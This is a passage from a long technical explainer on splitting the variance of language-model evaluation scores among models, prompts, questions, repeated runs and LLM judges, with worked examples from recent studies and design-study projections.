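Researchers can estimate how much every source in a crossed table of scores contributes by fitting one statistical model to the whole table. The model gives a variance component for each source and each interaction, and a source's main share is its component divided by the total. Such tables are much easier to fill when the sources are prompts, already trained language models and repeated runs, because each new score requires one more answer instead of one more training run.

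### From mean squares to variance components

Suppose three language models each receive two prompts, and each combination runs twice:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Model mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 56, 58 | 62, 64 | 60 |
| Model B | 64, 66 | 66, 68 | 66 |
| Model C | 72, 74 | 70, 72 | 72 |
| Prompt mean | 65 | 67 | 66 |

The classical method, which Marchenko (2006), in *Estimating variance components in Stata*, traces to Tippett (1931), starts from mean squares. To get a mean square, one adds up the squared deviations due to a source, counting each deviation once for every score it applies to, and divides by the number of deviations that are free to vary. The model means deviate from 66 by −6, 0 and +6. Their squares sum to 72, each mean covers four scores, and two of the three deviations are free, so the mean square is 72 × 4 / 2 = 144. The other three work the same way:

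| Source | Mean square | What it estimates | Component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 144 | R + 2I + 4M | M = 32 |
| Prompt | 12 | R + 2I + 6P | P = −0.67 |
| Model × prompt | 16 | R + 2I | I = 7 |
| Repeated runs | 2 | R | R = 2 |

Each model's mean includes some interaction and noise by chance, as the row means did in the earlier table of four scores. The third column shows these contributions, and solving from the bottom row up removes them. This gives R = 2, I = (16 − 2)/2 = 7, M = (144 − 16)/4 = 32, and P = (12 − 16)/6 = −0.67.

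### When a variance comes out negative

The prompt component is negative for the same reason as the −6 for initialisation in the four-score table. The two prompt means, 65 and 67, have a variance of 2. Each averages over three models and six runs, so interaction and noise alone would give them an expected variance of 7/3 + 2/6, or 2.67. The means happened to be closer together than they would be on average if prompts had no effect, so subtracting 2.67 from 2 gives −0.67.

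*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), a study of game-playing agents, follows the usual practice of reporting negative estimates as zero. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of automated decisions on complaints, does the same, although its only negative estimate, about −0.00000001, was too small to affect the shares. In the example above, setting the prompt component to zero leaves a total of 41, of which 78% comes from the models, 17% from the interaction and 5% from the runs.

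Thompson (1962), in *The Problem of Negative Estimates of Variance Components*, proposed merging the mean square that is too small with the one it should exceed. Merging the prompt's mean square of 12 with the interaction's 16 gives 14.7, with the interaction counted twice because it has two free deviations. This lowers the interaction component from 7 to 6.3 and hardly changes the others.

There are also reasons to leave the estimate negative. *Randomization-based models for experiments* (2013) cites work recommending this because it keeps the false-positive rate of later tests under control. Replacing only the negative values with zeros also raises the average when components are averaged over many benchmarks. In a small experiment, the sign is weak evidence about the true component, because a component just above zero is likely to have a negative estimate when there are fewer than five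 treatments and fewer than 25 replicates.

### Restricted maximum likelihood

Mixed models reach the components by another route. A mixed model writes each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + prompt effect + interaction effect + run effect

The statistical model assumes that each kind of effect follows a normal distribution with its own variance. Software then searches for the variances that make the observed scores most probable.

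Ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates the variance on average, because it measures deviations from the estimated mean as if that were the true mean. For two scores of 80 and 84, it gives a variance of 4. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) uses only differences between scores, which do not depend on the overall mean. The two scores differ by 4, and the square of such a difference is on average twice the variance, so REML gives 16/2 = 8.

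When every cell has the same number of scores, REML and the mean squares give the same variance components, as Marchenko shows on a real table. They differ when the mean squares give a negative estimate, because REML doesn't go below zero. In the example, REML gives Thompson's merged values.

REML's main practical advantage is that it works even when cells are missing. If model A's scores on prompt 1 go missing, the model's mean rises from 60 to 63 only because it did worse on that prompt. The mean squares then mix the effects of models and prompts, and statisticians have proposed several corrections that can give different answers. In REML, the variances determine how similar any two scores should be. Two scores from the same model share a model effect, and two runs in the same cell share everything except the run effect. REML uses these similarities to calculate the probability of the scores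 that exist, so missing scores don't enter the calculation.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, deleted 3% of 7,200 simulated ratings at random and found that no variance component changed by more than 0.001. Gaps in real data may do more harm. If a model's output fails to parse mainly when the answer is bad, the remaining scores overstate the model's performance, and REML cannot correct for this. Mostly empty tables, which are common on agent leaderboards, are also much harder to analyse than tables with a few gaps.

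### The method arrives in machine learning

In *DECoVaC*, Boquet, Delisle and colleagues (2019) applied mixed models to training runs. They took three algorithms that learn to recognise new kinds of image from five examples each, and trained every algorithm with two optimisers, ten random seeds, 15 hyperparameter configurations per seed and ten reruns of each combination, for a total of 9,000 runs. The model treats differences between algorithms and optimisers as fixed effects, so they do not count towards the variance. Hyperparameters account for 79% of the remaining variance, seeds for 1% and the residual for 19%.

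In the terms used earlier, the 1% is the seeds' main share, and their total share could be many times larger. The fitted model gives each seed a single effect shared by all three algorithms and every hyperparameter configuration. But there is no reason to expect a seed that sets good starting weights for one network to do so for another, so most of the seeds' effect must end up in the residual.

In information retrieval, researchers had already been splitting the variance of scores with ANOVA. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, replaced it with mixed models and added a reliability coefficient from educational testing:

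φ = σ²_items / (σ²_items + σ²_error)

Here σ²_items is the variance between the test items, and σ²_error is the sum of all the other components. They cite a common convention in which a φ below 50% is poor, 50–75% is moderate, 75–90% is good and above 90% is excellent.

Their worked example tests a method for fine-tuning a model that summarises news articles. They trained the model with every combination of three strengths of a regularisation parameter, two noise distributions and five seeds. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. For single words (ROUGE-1), the articles accounted for 56% of the variance, the regularisation parameter for 15%, and seeds for less than 1%. For the longest matching sequences (ROUGE-L), the parameter's share rose to 28% and φ fell to 48%, which counts as poor.

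These shares explain why the new method's best configuration beat the best baseline on ROUGE-1, 44.72 to 44.15, while its average over all 30 configurations was only 41.06, well below the baseline. Its inventors had designed it to make fine-tuning more stable, but its advantage depended on finding the right value of one parameter.

The coefficient is easy to overinterpret because it rises when the test items differ more. If the variance between articles doubled and the noise stayed the same, φ for ROUGE-1 would rise from 56% to 72%. It measures how consistently an evaluation separates easy articles from hard ones, so a benchmark can have a high coefficient and still be bad at separating two similar models.

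### Twelve language models, ten prompts and a plastic bottle

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, fitted such a model to the outputs of 12 language models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the Alternate Uses Task, a standard creativity test, and asked for things one could do with a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times on each language model, which gave 12,000 responses. An automated system scored the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores within each response. They also counted the ideas in each response, a measure called fluency.

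| Source | Originality | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

(The 10.8% is what remains after subtracting the three published shares for fluency.)

For originality, the prompt mattered nearly as much as the model. The two also interacted: Grok 4.1, for example, came first when the prompt told it that it was the most creative person on the planet, and 11th when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

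The published shares can be checked by applying the method of mean squares to the published test statistics. For originality, the mean squares were 4,001 for prompts, 3,607 for models and 121 for the interaction, in units where the mean square for runs is 1. The same subtractions as in the small table give 39% for models, 36% for prompts, 13% for the interaction and 11% for runs, close to the published shares. Ranking the sources by their test statistics would wrongly put prompts ahead of models. Prompts have the larger mean square despite their smaller component because each prompt's mean covers 12 models, while each model's mean covers only ten prompts.

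All these figures are shares of the variance of a single response. Averaging ten responses from each combination reduces the runs' share of the variance in fluency from 34% to about 5%. Repetition helps less for originality, where runs contribute less to begin with. Haase and colleagues are right that one response per prompt is risky, but how risky depends heavily on the measure.

The 34% also describes most of the language models poorly. GPT 5.1 produced 153 ideas on average, and with one prompt its count had a standard deviation of 188. Mistral Nemo produced about 11 ideas, with standard deviations between 1 and 3. The mixed model assumes that run-to-run variance is the same for every language model and prompt, so its estimate averages over variances that differ greatly. According to the published standard deviations, GPT 5.1 and two versions of Qwen 3 account for about 93% of the run-to-run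 variance in fluency. Analysing the logarithm of the count, or using a model designed for counts, would give a more representative figure.

### What the shares depend on

The ten prompts were not ten arbitrary wordings of one request. One was a plain baseline and four were minor variations on it, with changes such as new phrasing or spelling mistakes. The other five were deliberate strategies, and three of these pushed openly for unusual ideas. Most of the prompt variance comes from those three. The published averages for each combination make it possible to recalculate the originality shares for other selections:

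| Source | All models and prompts | Without Gemini 3 Pro | Baseline and minor variations only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 39% | 22% | 66% |
| Prompt | 36% | 47% | 10% |
| Model × prompt | 13% | 17% | 6% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 14% | 18% |

With only the baseline prompt and its minor variations, the prompt's share of the variance falls from 36% to 10%. The smaller figure is the relevant one for randomness from prompt wording, because choosing between a plain request and "be bold, be weird" is a deliberate decision. Leaving out Gemini 3 Pro, whose ideas were by far the most original, nearly halves the models' share. It also raises the prompt's share from 36% to 47%, because the total variance is smaller.

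Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, found an even more extreme case. The study asked three AI services about 20 brands in eight languages and scored the sentiment of 12,933 answers with an automatic classifier. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance. This share fell to 5.1% without English, but was 27–28% without any one of the other languages. English made up an eighth of the answers but 591 of the 668 that the classifier labelled negative. The classifier's documented sentiment training included English but none of the other seven languages, so the difference may come from the scoring rather than the answers.

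When English was left out, the variance between brands fell by almost half, but the brands' share of the total variance rose from 1.5% to 2.2% because the total fell by a larger proportion. Readers can't see this in a study that reports only percentages, so it is worth publishing the variance components too.

The shares of variance also depend on the task, and Haase and colleagues used only one task about one object. They cite earlier work suggesting that the choice of object has little effect on creativity scores, but they expect different shares for coding or mathematics. Even for the same responses, the shares differed considerably between originality and fluency.

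Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, give a better idea of the range across tasks. They had ten open language models rate thousands of words on 14 scales, five times per word, and fitted a separate mixed model for each scale. The interaction between language model and word accounted for 4.8% of the variance in ratings of how pleasant a word is, and 34.0% in ratings of how masculine or feminine it is.

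The size of the model component also depends on what counts as a "language model". Haase and colleagues kept each provider's default settings, so their model component includes differences in temperature and hidden system prompts. This suits a comparison of products as people use them, but it is less informative about the underlying networks. A provider could change its model's contribution by changing these defaults, without retraining anything.

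### Three models are too few

Haase and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 35.8–37.1% for the prompt's share of the variance in originality. They calculated it by resampling the runs within each combination of model and prompt, keeping the same 12 models and ten prompts. The interval therefore shows how much the share would change if they repeated the runs, but not how much it would change with ten new prompts of a similar mix.

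That uncertainty is much larger. If the effects of a source follow a normal distribution, and the experiment measures each one precisely, the number of levels (here, the number of prompts or models) sets the width of the interval:

| Levels | True variance as a multiple of the estimate (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.27 to 39 |
| 4 | 0.32 to 14 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.63 to 1.8 |
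| 100 | 0.77 to 1.3 |

With ten prompts and the other components held at their estimates, the prompt could account for about 20% to 65% of the variance in originality. More runs would not narrow this range, because they only measure the same ten prompts more precisely.

The problem is worst in Kishore's tutorial, which simulates three language models grading 120 written requests by learners of English, with four versions of the grading prompt and five runs of each combination, for 7,200 ratings in total. The variance component for run-to-run variation is 0.108, with a 95% interval from 0.104 to 0.112. The component for differences in severity between the models is 0.077, but its interval runs from 0.020 to 4.136 because the data include only three models. If the other components stayed at their estimates, the models' severity could account for anywhere from 1% to 73% of the variance.

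Real data can give a result similar to the simulation's. In Marchenko's example, which uses laboratory measurements from four machines, the component for machines is 57.7, with an interval from 8.5 to 390.

Fields differ, partly by custom, in how many levels they consider enough. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, found rules of thumb of five to eight in ecology, 10–20 in psychology and 30–50 in sociology. Based on their simulations, they suggest starting with a mixed model however few levels there are, and abandoning it only if it estimates a variance of exactly zero or fails in a similar way. That advice is for researchers who want an average effect and treat the variance as a nuisance parameter. Estimating the variance itself takes more levels, and even 30 leave an uncertainty of almost a factor of two, as the table above shows.

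An interval can hide how few models or seeds a study used if it comes from resampling something else. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* attributes 47% of the variance within complaints to differences between the two language models that rewrote them. Its intervals come from resampling the 1,000 complaints, so they don't reflect the uncertainty from using only two rewriting models. Reveron-Fonseca resampled the training seeds, which is the right choice for a claim about seeds. Even with 30 seeds, the interval for the seed component included zero when the outcome was a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned its task.

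Prompts are easier to add than language models, since writing another one takes almost no effort. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings that experts have checked for equivalence. Fewer suitable language models are available, and many of them come from the same few companies. A researcher with three models can treat them as fixed, which means comparing those three directly and making no claim about the variance among language models in general.

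## Separating the choice of questions from the randomness of answers

Evaluating one model with one fixed prompt still involves two sources of randomness. The benchmark could have contained other questions of the same kind, and the model could have answered the same questions differently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variance from the first source data variance and the variance from the second prediction variance. By the law of total variance, they add up to the variance of a single answer to a randomly drawn question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already split scores this way. Wang then measured both parts for all pairs of models on many benchmarks, using millions of graded answers.

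### Four questions with different solve rates

Suppose a benchmark scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each question then has a solve rate p, the probability that the model gets it right. Since 0 and 1 equal their own squares, the average squared score on a question is also p. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so the answers to one question have variance p − p², or p(1 − p). Writing p̄ for the average solve rate over all questions,

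prediction variance = average of p(1 − p)

data variance = average of (p − p̄)²

total variance = p̄(1 − p̄)

Here is an example with four questions:

| Question | Solve rate p | p(1 − p) | (p − 0.6)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The total variance is 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.24, which equals 0.6 × 0.4. The randomness of the answers causes 58% of it and the choice of questions 42%. The total depends only on the model's accuracy, and the solve rates determine how it divides between the two sources. A model that got 60% of questions right every time and the rest wrong every time would also have a total of 0.24, but all of it would come from the choice of questions.

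As with the code variants of Mahmud and colleagues, K answers to each of N questions give an average score with variance

(data variance + prediction variance / K) / N

Miller considers a case where solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the data variance 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the score by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

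### Why reruns miss the data variance

Rerunning the four-question benchmark gives new answers to the same four questions. The expected accuracy is 60% in every run, and the scores have a variance of 0.14/4 around it, or a standard deviation of 19 points. The data variance of 0.10 contributes nothing because the average difficulty of the questions doesn't change. If each run used four newly drawn questions, the standard deviation would be 24 points.

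A deterministic model gets the same score every time it is rerun on the same questions. In one of Wang's examples, two such models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and model A gets 50 right while model B gets 52. The gap would be the same on every rerun, but a new set of 100 questions would typically change either model's score by about five, so the gap is weak evidence that B is better.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents repeatedly on the same 500 issues, so the spread of their results also leaves out the data variance. *Signal and Noise* measures noise as the relative standard deviation of a model's scores over the last few checkpoints (saved states) of its training. This measure takes little compute and correlates well across benchmarks with the noise from initialisation and data order, but it also leaves out the data variance because the benchmark stays fixed.

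Evaluators can leave out the data variance when they report accuracy on only the exact questions in the benchmark. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call this benchmark accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3. They distinguish it from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have contained. Evaluators often report the two as one quantity. Zhou and colleagues drew the same distinction for their programming problems. In the four-question example, the standard error is 19 points for benchmark accuracy and 24 for generalized accuracy, which includes the data variance.

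Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, the usual standard error (the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n) gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The paper introducing Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, used only prediction noise for its confidence intervals, which Wang calls incorrect. Under NIST's distinction, these intervals are right for the tasks in the benchmark but too narrow for claims about tasks of that kind in general.

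NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which extend the mixed model to yes-or-no scores and give every question its own random difficulty. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the questions. They also separated the variance between questions (data variance) from the variance within them (prediction variance). The evaluated models averaged about 83% on both word problems about small tables and questions about whether arguments are logically valid. Their answers were more consistent on the table problems, and solve rates varied more between those problems. For right-or-wrong scores, the second result nearly follows from the first. Total variance at 83% accuracy is about 0.14 on either task, so less prediction variance means more data variance.

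Comparing the final scores of reruns is also an inefficient way to measure prediction variance. With five runs of 100 questions, one can take the variance of the five final scores, or calculate the variance of the five answers to each question and average over the questions. Wang simulated both methods with coin-flip answers, and the first estimate had about 500 times the variance of the second. The second method assumes that answers to different questions are independent. This holds if the model samples each answer separately, but a training seed can make a model better or worse at many questions at once. The question-by-question calculation misses this shared effect, which the variance of the final scores includes.

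### Comparing two models on the same questions

Most evaluations compare models, and in a comparison the data variance can largely cancel. If A and B are two models' scores on the same randomly drawn question,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The models answer separately, so on any given question the randomness in their answers is unrelated. The covariance between their scores comes entirely from their solve rates, which tend to be high or low on the same questions. Pairing the scores by question therefore reduces the data variance but not the prediction variance.

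Suppose model B has solve rates of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 on the four questions, for an accuracy of 65%. Its advantage over A on these questions is 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which hardly varies.

| | Data variance | Prediction variance | Total | Data share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A alone | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.240 | 42% |
| Model B alone | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.228 | 45% |
| Difference, separate questions | 0.203 | 0.265 | 0.468 | 43% |
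| Difference, same questions | 0.003 | 0.265 | 0.268 | 1% |

Pairing lowers the total variance by 43% and makes repeated answers to each question much more useful. With ten answers per question, the variance of the paired difference falls to about 0.029. Without pairing, the variance of the difference would stay above 0.2 however many answers one collected per question.

The shares shift in much the same way on real benchmarks. The paper's companion website, also called *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives standard errors in percentage points for training curves on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Squaring them gives the data share:

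| | Data standard error | Total standard error | Data share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified, one model | 1.8 | 2.2 | 67% |
| Verified, paired difference | 0.22 | 1.9 | 1% |
| Pro, one model | 1.3 | 1.6 | 66% |
| Pro, paired difference | 0.25 | 1.5 | 3% |

The choice of questions accounts for two thirds of the variance in one model's score but almost none of the variance in the difference between two similar models' scores.

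### Prediction noise usually exceeds data noise

Across the benchmarks Wang studied, paired prediction noise was usually larger than paired data noise. MATH500 has 500 math problems, and each model answered each problem about 1,000 times. On this benchmark, the prediction standard error was typically more than twice the data standard error, so data variance was less than a fifth of the total.

The gap was wider for two versions of a model trained from the same checkpoint. On a SWE-bench Verified training curve, Wang puts the data standard error at about one sixth of the prediction standard error, which makes the data variance about 3% of the total. The website's rounded figures give a sixth for SWE-bench Pro and closer to a ninth for Verified. With one answer per issue, the paired difference between the two versions was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each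 issue's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. A ratio of one sixth would give 3.6, so the two results are consistent.

HumanEval, an older coding test, has only 164 problems. At 50% accuracy, one model's score has a standard error of 3.9 points, and an unpaired difference between two models must reach about 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this threshold to about 8 points when used alone, because pairing reduces only the variance from the choice of questions and averaging reduces only the variance from the randomness of answers. Using both lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points for typical pairs of models.

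The total noise turned out to be easier to predict than its parts. For a paired comparison with one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N), the same as for one model. Wang explains this with a distribution of solve rates concentrated near 0 and 1, which makes each model's data variance equal to its prediction variance. If two models have the same solve rates, pairing removes both data variances and leaves the two prediction variances, which add up to one model's total variance. On 500 questions at 75% accuracy, the standard error is 1.9 points, so a reader should want a gap of nearly 4 points before believing that the models differ. The rule fails for models that are guessing on multiple-choice questions, because their solve rates are about the same on every question, which leaves little data variance for pairing to remove.

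The split between data and prediction variance also depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data variance dominated at temperature 0.2 and prediction variance at 0.8, with a similar total. Miller's example, in which solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shows why. If the temperature drops to zero, every rate above one half becomes 1 and every rate below becomes 0. Prediction variance falls from 1/6 to 0 and data variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total doesn't change. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because averaging over repeated answers to each question can remove prediction variance but not data variance.

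Like the row means in the golden-model method, solve rates estimated from K answers vary partly by chance. This adds about 1/K of the prediction variance to the estimated data variance, which matters when the data variance is small. Wang found that, with five answers per question on MATH500, the estimated paired data variance was off by about 70% if this excess was not subtracted, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

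Averaging also makes trivial differences statistically significant. If A answers every true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and B 61%, averaging enough answers will show that B is better, even though a majority vote over many answers would bring both models to 100%. Wang recommends averaging for most controlled experiments, but notes that it doesn't show whether a difference is large enough to matter. Wang's data all come from right-or-wrong benchmarks, so the pattern may not hold for graded essays or ratings.

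### Item difficulty and prompt wording

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-part formula to separate item difficulty from the effect of changing the prompt. The researchers altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should not change the right answer, such as by adding typos, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt or a persona for the model to adopt, or by paraphrasing. Each question's score is averaged over all its versions, and the first term, item difficulty, is the variance of these averages across questions. The second term is the average variance between versions of the same question, which they attribute to the prompt.

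The prompt accounted for roughly half of the total variance for most of the open models, which came from the Llama and Qwen families, and more than about a quarter for two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Its share was over half on MMLU and GPQA and well below half on the other four benchmarks. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

The less natural alterations caused most of the loss in accuracy. Quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, and scattered extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5 points. Paraphrases changed Claude's average by at most 0.4 points, though they lowered GPT-5's by about five. As with the creative prompts of Haase and colleagues, the prompt could well account for a smaller share of the variance if the only alterations were ordinary rewordings.

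These are shares of the variance of a single answer, and they are a poor guide to the variance of a benchmark score. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the standard deviation of accuracy across the original and its 15 alterations, calculated from the published averages, was 6.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.3 for Qwen3 32B. The corresponding variances are only about 2% and 0.3% of the variance of a single answer. Most of the prompt's share must therefore come from interaction, where an alteration makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, or from randomness in the answers.

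This kind of interaction averages out over many questions, but an alteration's average effect does not, because the choice of prompt, like a training seed, affects every question at once. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of Llama's score from all other sources would fall to about 1.5 points, while the choice of alteration would still contribute 6.5 points. That choice causes 2% of the variance of one answer, but it would cause about 95% of the variance of the score.

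### Where the unmodelled variance goes

A two-part split assigns all of the variance to its two parts, even if something else also varied during the experiment. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question once and assumed that the models were nearly deterministic. Any randomness in the answers therefore counts as prompt variance, and they rightly call the prompt part an upper bound. With repeated runs, their formula would have a third term for this randomness.

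Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, collected the data needed to separate the two. They gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and drew five answers per wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings of a question disagreed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, answers disagreed 17.2% of the time when the wordings differed and 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same.

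Two independent right-or-wrong answers disagree with a probability of twice their variance, so these rates correspond to variances of 0.086 and 0.033. Wording caused the difference of 0.053, which is about 62% of the variance within a question. The design of the evaluation determines which term includes this effect. With one answer per wording, as in *Brittlebench*, all 0.086 would count as prompt variance. With many answers to one wording per question, as in Wang's analysis, the 0.033 would count as prediction variance and the 0.053 as data variance, because an unlucky wording lowers a question's score just as a hard question does.

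Randomness in grading can also be hidden this way. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language education with 1,000 tasks, reports that 85–92% of the variance lies between tasks when each model runs three times. The remainder combines randomness in the responses with randomness in the judge, so readers can't tell which of them to improve. The high share of variance between tasks is also consistent with Wang's finding, because it applies to one model's score rather than to a paired difference.

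A source that never varies adds to neither the data variance nor the prediction variance. Anthropic gives the example of limits on computing resources in agent evaluations. Tight limits favour agents that write lean code, while generous limits favour those that install heavyweight tools. If an evaluator uses the same limit for every task and every run, its effect won't appear in either variance, however much a different limit would have changed the scores.

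## Judges and prompts in safety benchmarks

In most safety benchmarks, one language model (the judge) labels another model's responses as safe or unsafe. The judge and its instructions usually stay the same throughout, so if they are too lenient, the whole score shifts. Adding more questions won't reveal this shift. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) varied both the judge and its prompt to estimate how much each adds to the uncertainty of the final score.

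### Three judges and 141 responses

Messing took 36 requests from AILuminate, an MLCommons safety benchmark that covers 12 hazard categories, such as hate speech and violent crime. Four models answered them, producing 141 usable responses, each counted as one item. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged every item eight times with each combination of five judge prompt wordings and three temperatures. Of the 50,760 labels, about 94% were "safe".

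With safe scored as 1 and unsafe as 0, a simplified version of the statistical model is

label = overall mean + item + prompt + judge + (item × prompt) + (item × judge) + (prompt × judge) + noise

The full version also has terms for temperature, which had almost no effect. Messing estimated the variance components by restricted maximum likelihood. If I, P and J are the components for items, prompts and judges, pairs of letters are interactions and E is the noise, then the average over N items, V prompts, M judges and R repeats has variance

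I/N + P/V + J/M + IP/(NV) + IJ/(NM) + PJ/(VM) + E/(NVMR)

Each component shrinks with the number of separate draws in the average. There are 141 items but only three judges, so a small judge component can matter more than a large item component:

| Source | Divided by | Share of one label's variance | Share of the benchmark score's variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 3 | 0.8% | 43.8% |
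| Item, within a hazard category | 141 | 18% | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 423 | 44% | 16.7% |
| Prompt × judge | 15 | 1% | 12.4% |
| Prompt | 5 | under 0.1% | under 0.5% |
| Noise | thousands | 28% | under 1% |
| Hazard category and the rest | varies | 8% | about 6% |

(Messing reports the last column and the larger entries in the third. The third column's entries for judge, prompt and prompt × judge come from working backwards through the divisors.)

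Differences in the judges' overall leniency cause less than 1% of the variance of a single label but 44% of the variance of the score. Disagreements about particular responses are far more common, but they mostly cancel out over the 141 items.

The shares therefore describe one experimental design. If the number of items changes and everything else stays the same, the formula gives:

| Items | Judge | Item | Item × judge | Prompt × judge | Other | Standard error, relative to 141 items |
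| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 47 | 23% | 33% | 27% | 7% | 10% | 1.37 |
| 141 | 44% | 21% | 17% | 12% | 6% | 1 |
| 1,410 | 72% | 3% | 3% | 20% | 1% | 0.78 |

The judges are equally inconsistent in every row, so their share of the variance grows as the other terms shrink. This constant inconsistency is also why ten times as many items reduce the standard error by only 22%.

### Projecting the error of other designs

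A design study (D-study), a method from generalizability theory in educational testing, uses the same formula to compare evaluation designs before anyone runs them. Researchers first fill a crossed table to estimate the variance components, then calculate the variance for other numbers of items, prompts, judges and repeats.

The published shares are enough to reconstruct Messing's main comparison approximately. This table keeps the 141 items and sets the variance of the largest design to 100:

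| Source | 1 prompt, 1 judge, 1 run | 3 prompts, 3 judges, 1 run | 5 prompts, 3 judges, 8 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 131 | 44 | 44 |
| Prompt × judge | 186 | 21 | 12 |
| Item × judge | 50 | 17 | 17 |
| Items and hazard categories | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Everything else | 38 | 5 | 1 |
| Total variance | 431 | 112 | 100 |
| Judge calls per item | 1 | 9 | 120 |

Messing reports that the second design has a 49% lower standard error than the first, at nine times the cost. The third costs 120 times as much as the first and lowers the error by only about another 5%. Most of that further reduction comes from averaging the prompt × judge interaction over five prompts instead of three, while the judge and item terms stay the same.

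Most of the improvement comes from the extra judges. Using three judges with one prompt lowers the standard error by 38%, compared with about 19% for three prompts with one judge. Messing also compared 360 designs by cost and found that a design with fewer items and more judges would lower the error by 9% at the same cost as the one-judge design.

The best design is different for MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge. Messing tested three models on 200 MMLU questions. Differences between questions on the same subject caused 43.4% of the variance of a single answer's score, the interaction between question and model caused 20.6%, and prompt wording caused 0.5%. The best approach in the design study was therefore to add questions first, and to add prompts only after all 200 questions were in use. With a large budget, this had half the error of asking each question three times with one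 prompt.

In simulations, the design study picked the best single change 98% of the time. Its error estimates are less reliable when the pilot is small. Messing tested this on a separate task, in which judges assessed how conservative responses were. A pilot with 30 of the 150 items was used to predict the variance of the full experiment. The prediction was within 6% when judges compared pairs of responses, but about 25% too low when they rated single responses from 1 to 5. In both cases, the pilot correctly identified the largest variance component.

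### Judge offsets on graded benchmarks

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) found that judges accounted for an even larger share of the variance on two benchmarks with graded scores. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions scored from 1 to 10, and MindEval has 50 simulated therapy sessions scored from 1 to 5. Five models completed both benchmarks and also judged the responses, including their own.

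With one judge and one answer per question, the judges' offsets (how far each judge's average lies from the average of all five) made up more than 94% of the variance of each model's MT-Bench score. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the calculation is:

| Source | Variance of one score | Share of one score's variance | Divided by | Share of the benchmark score's variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | 1.530 | 36% | 80 | 1.9% |
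| Answer | 0.266 | 6% | 80 | 0.3% |
| Judge | 0.947 | 22% | 1 | 95.8% |
| Residual | 1.486 | 35% | 80 | 1.9% |

This result differs from Messing's 43.8% partly because Messing averaged over three judges. Zhu and colleagues didn't vary the judge prompt, so their offsets include any interaction between judge and prompt. A fairer comparison is with Messing's judge and prompt × judge terms combined, which would make up about 74% of the variance with one judge and one prompt.

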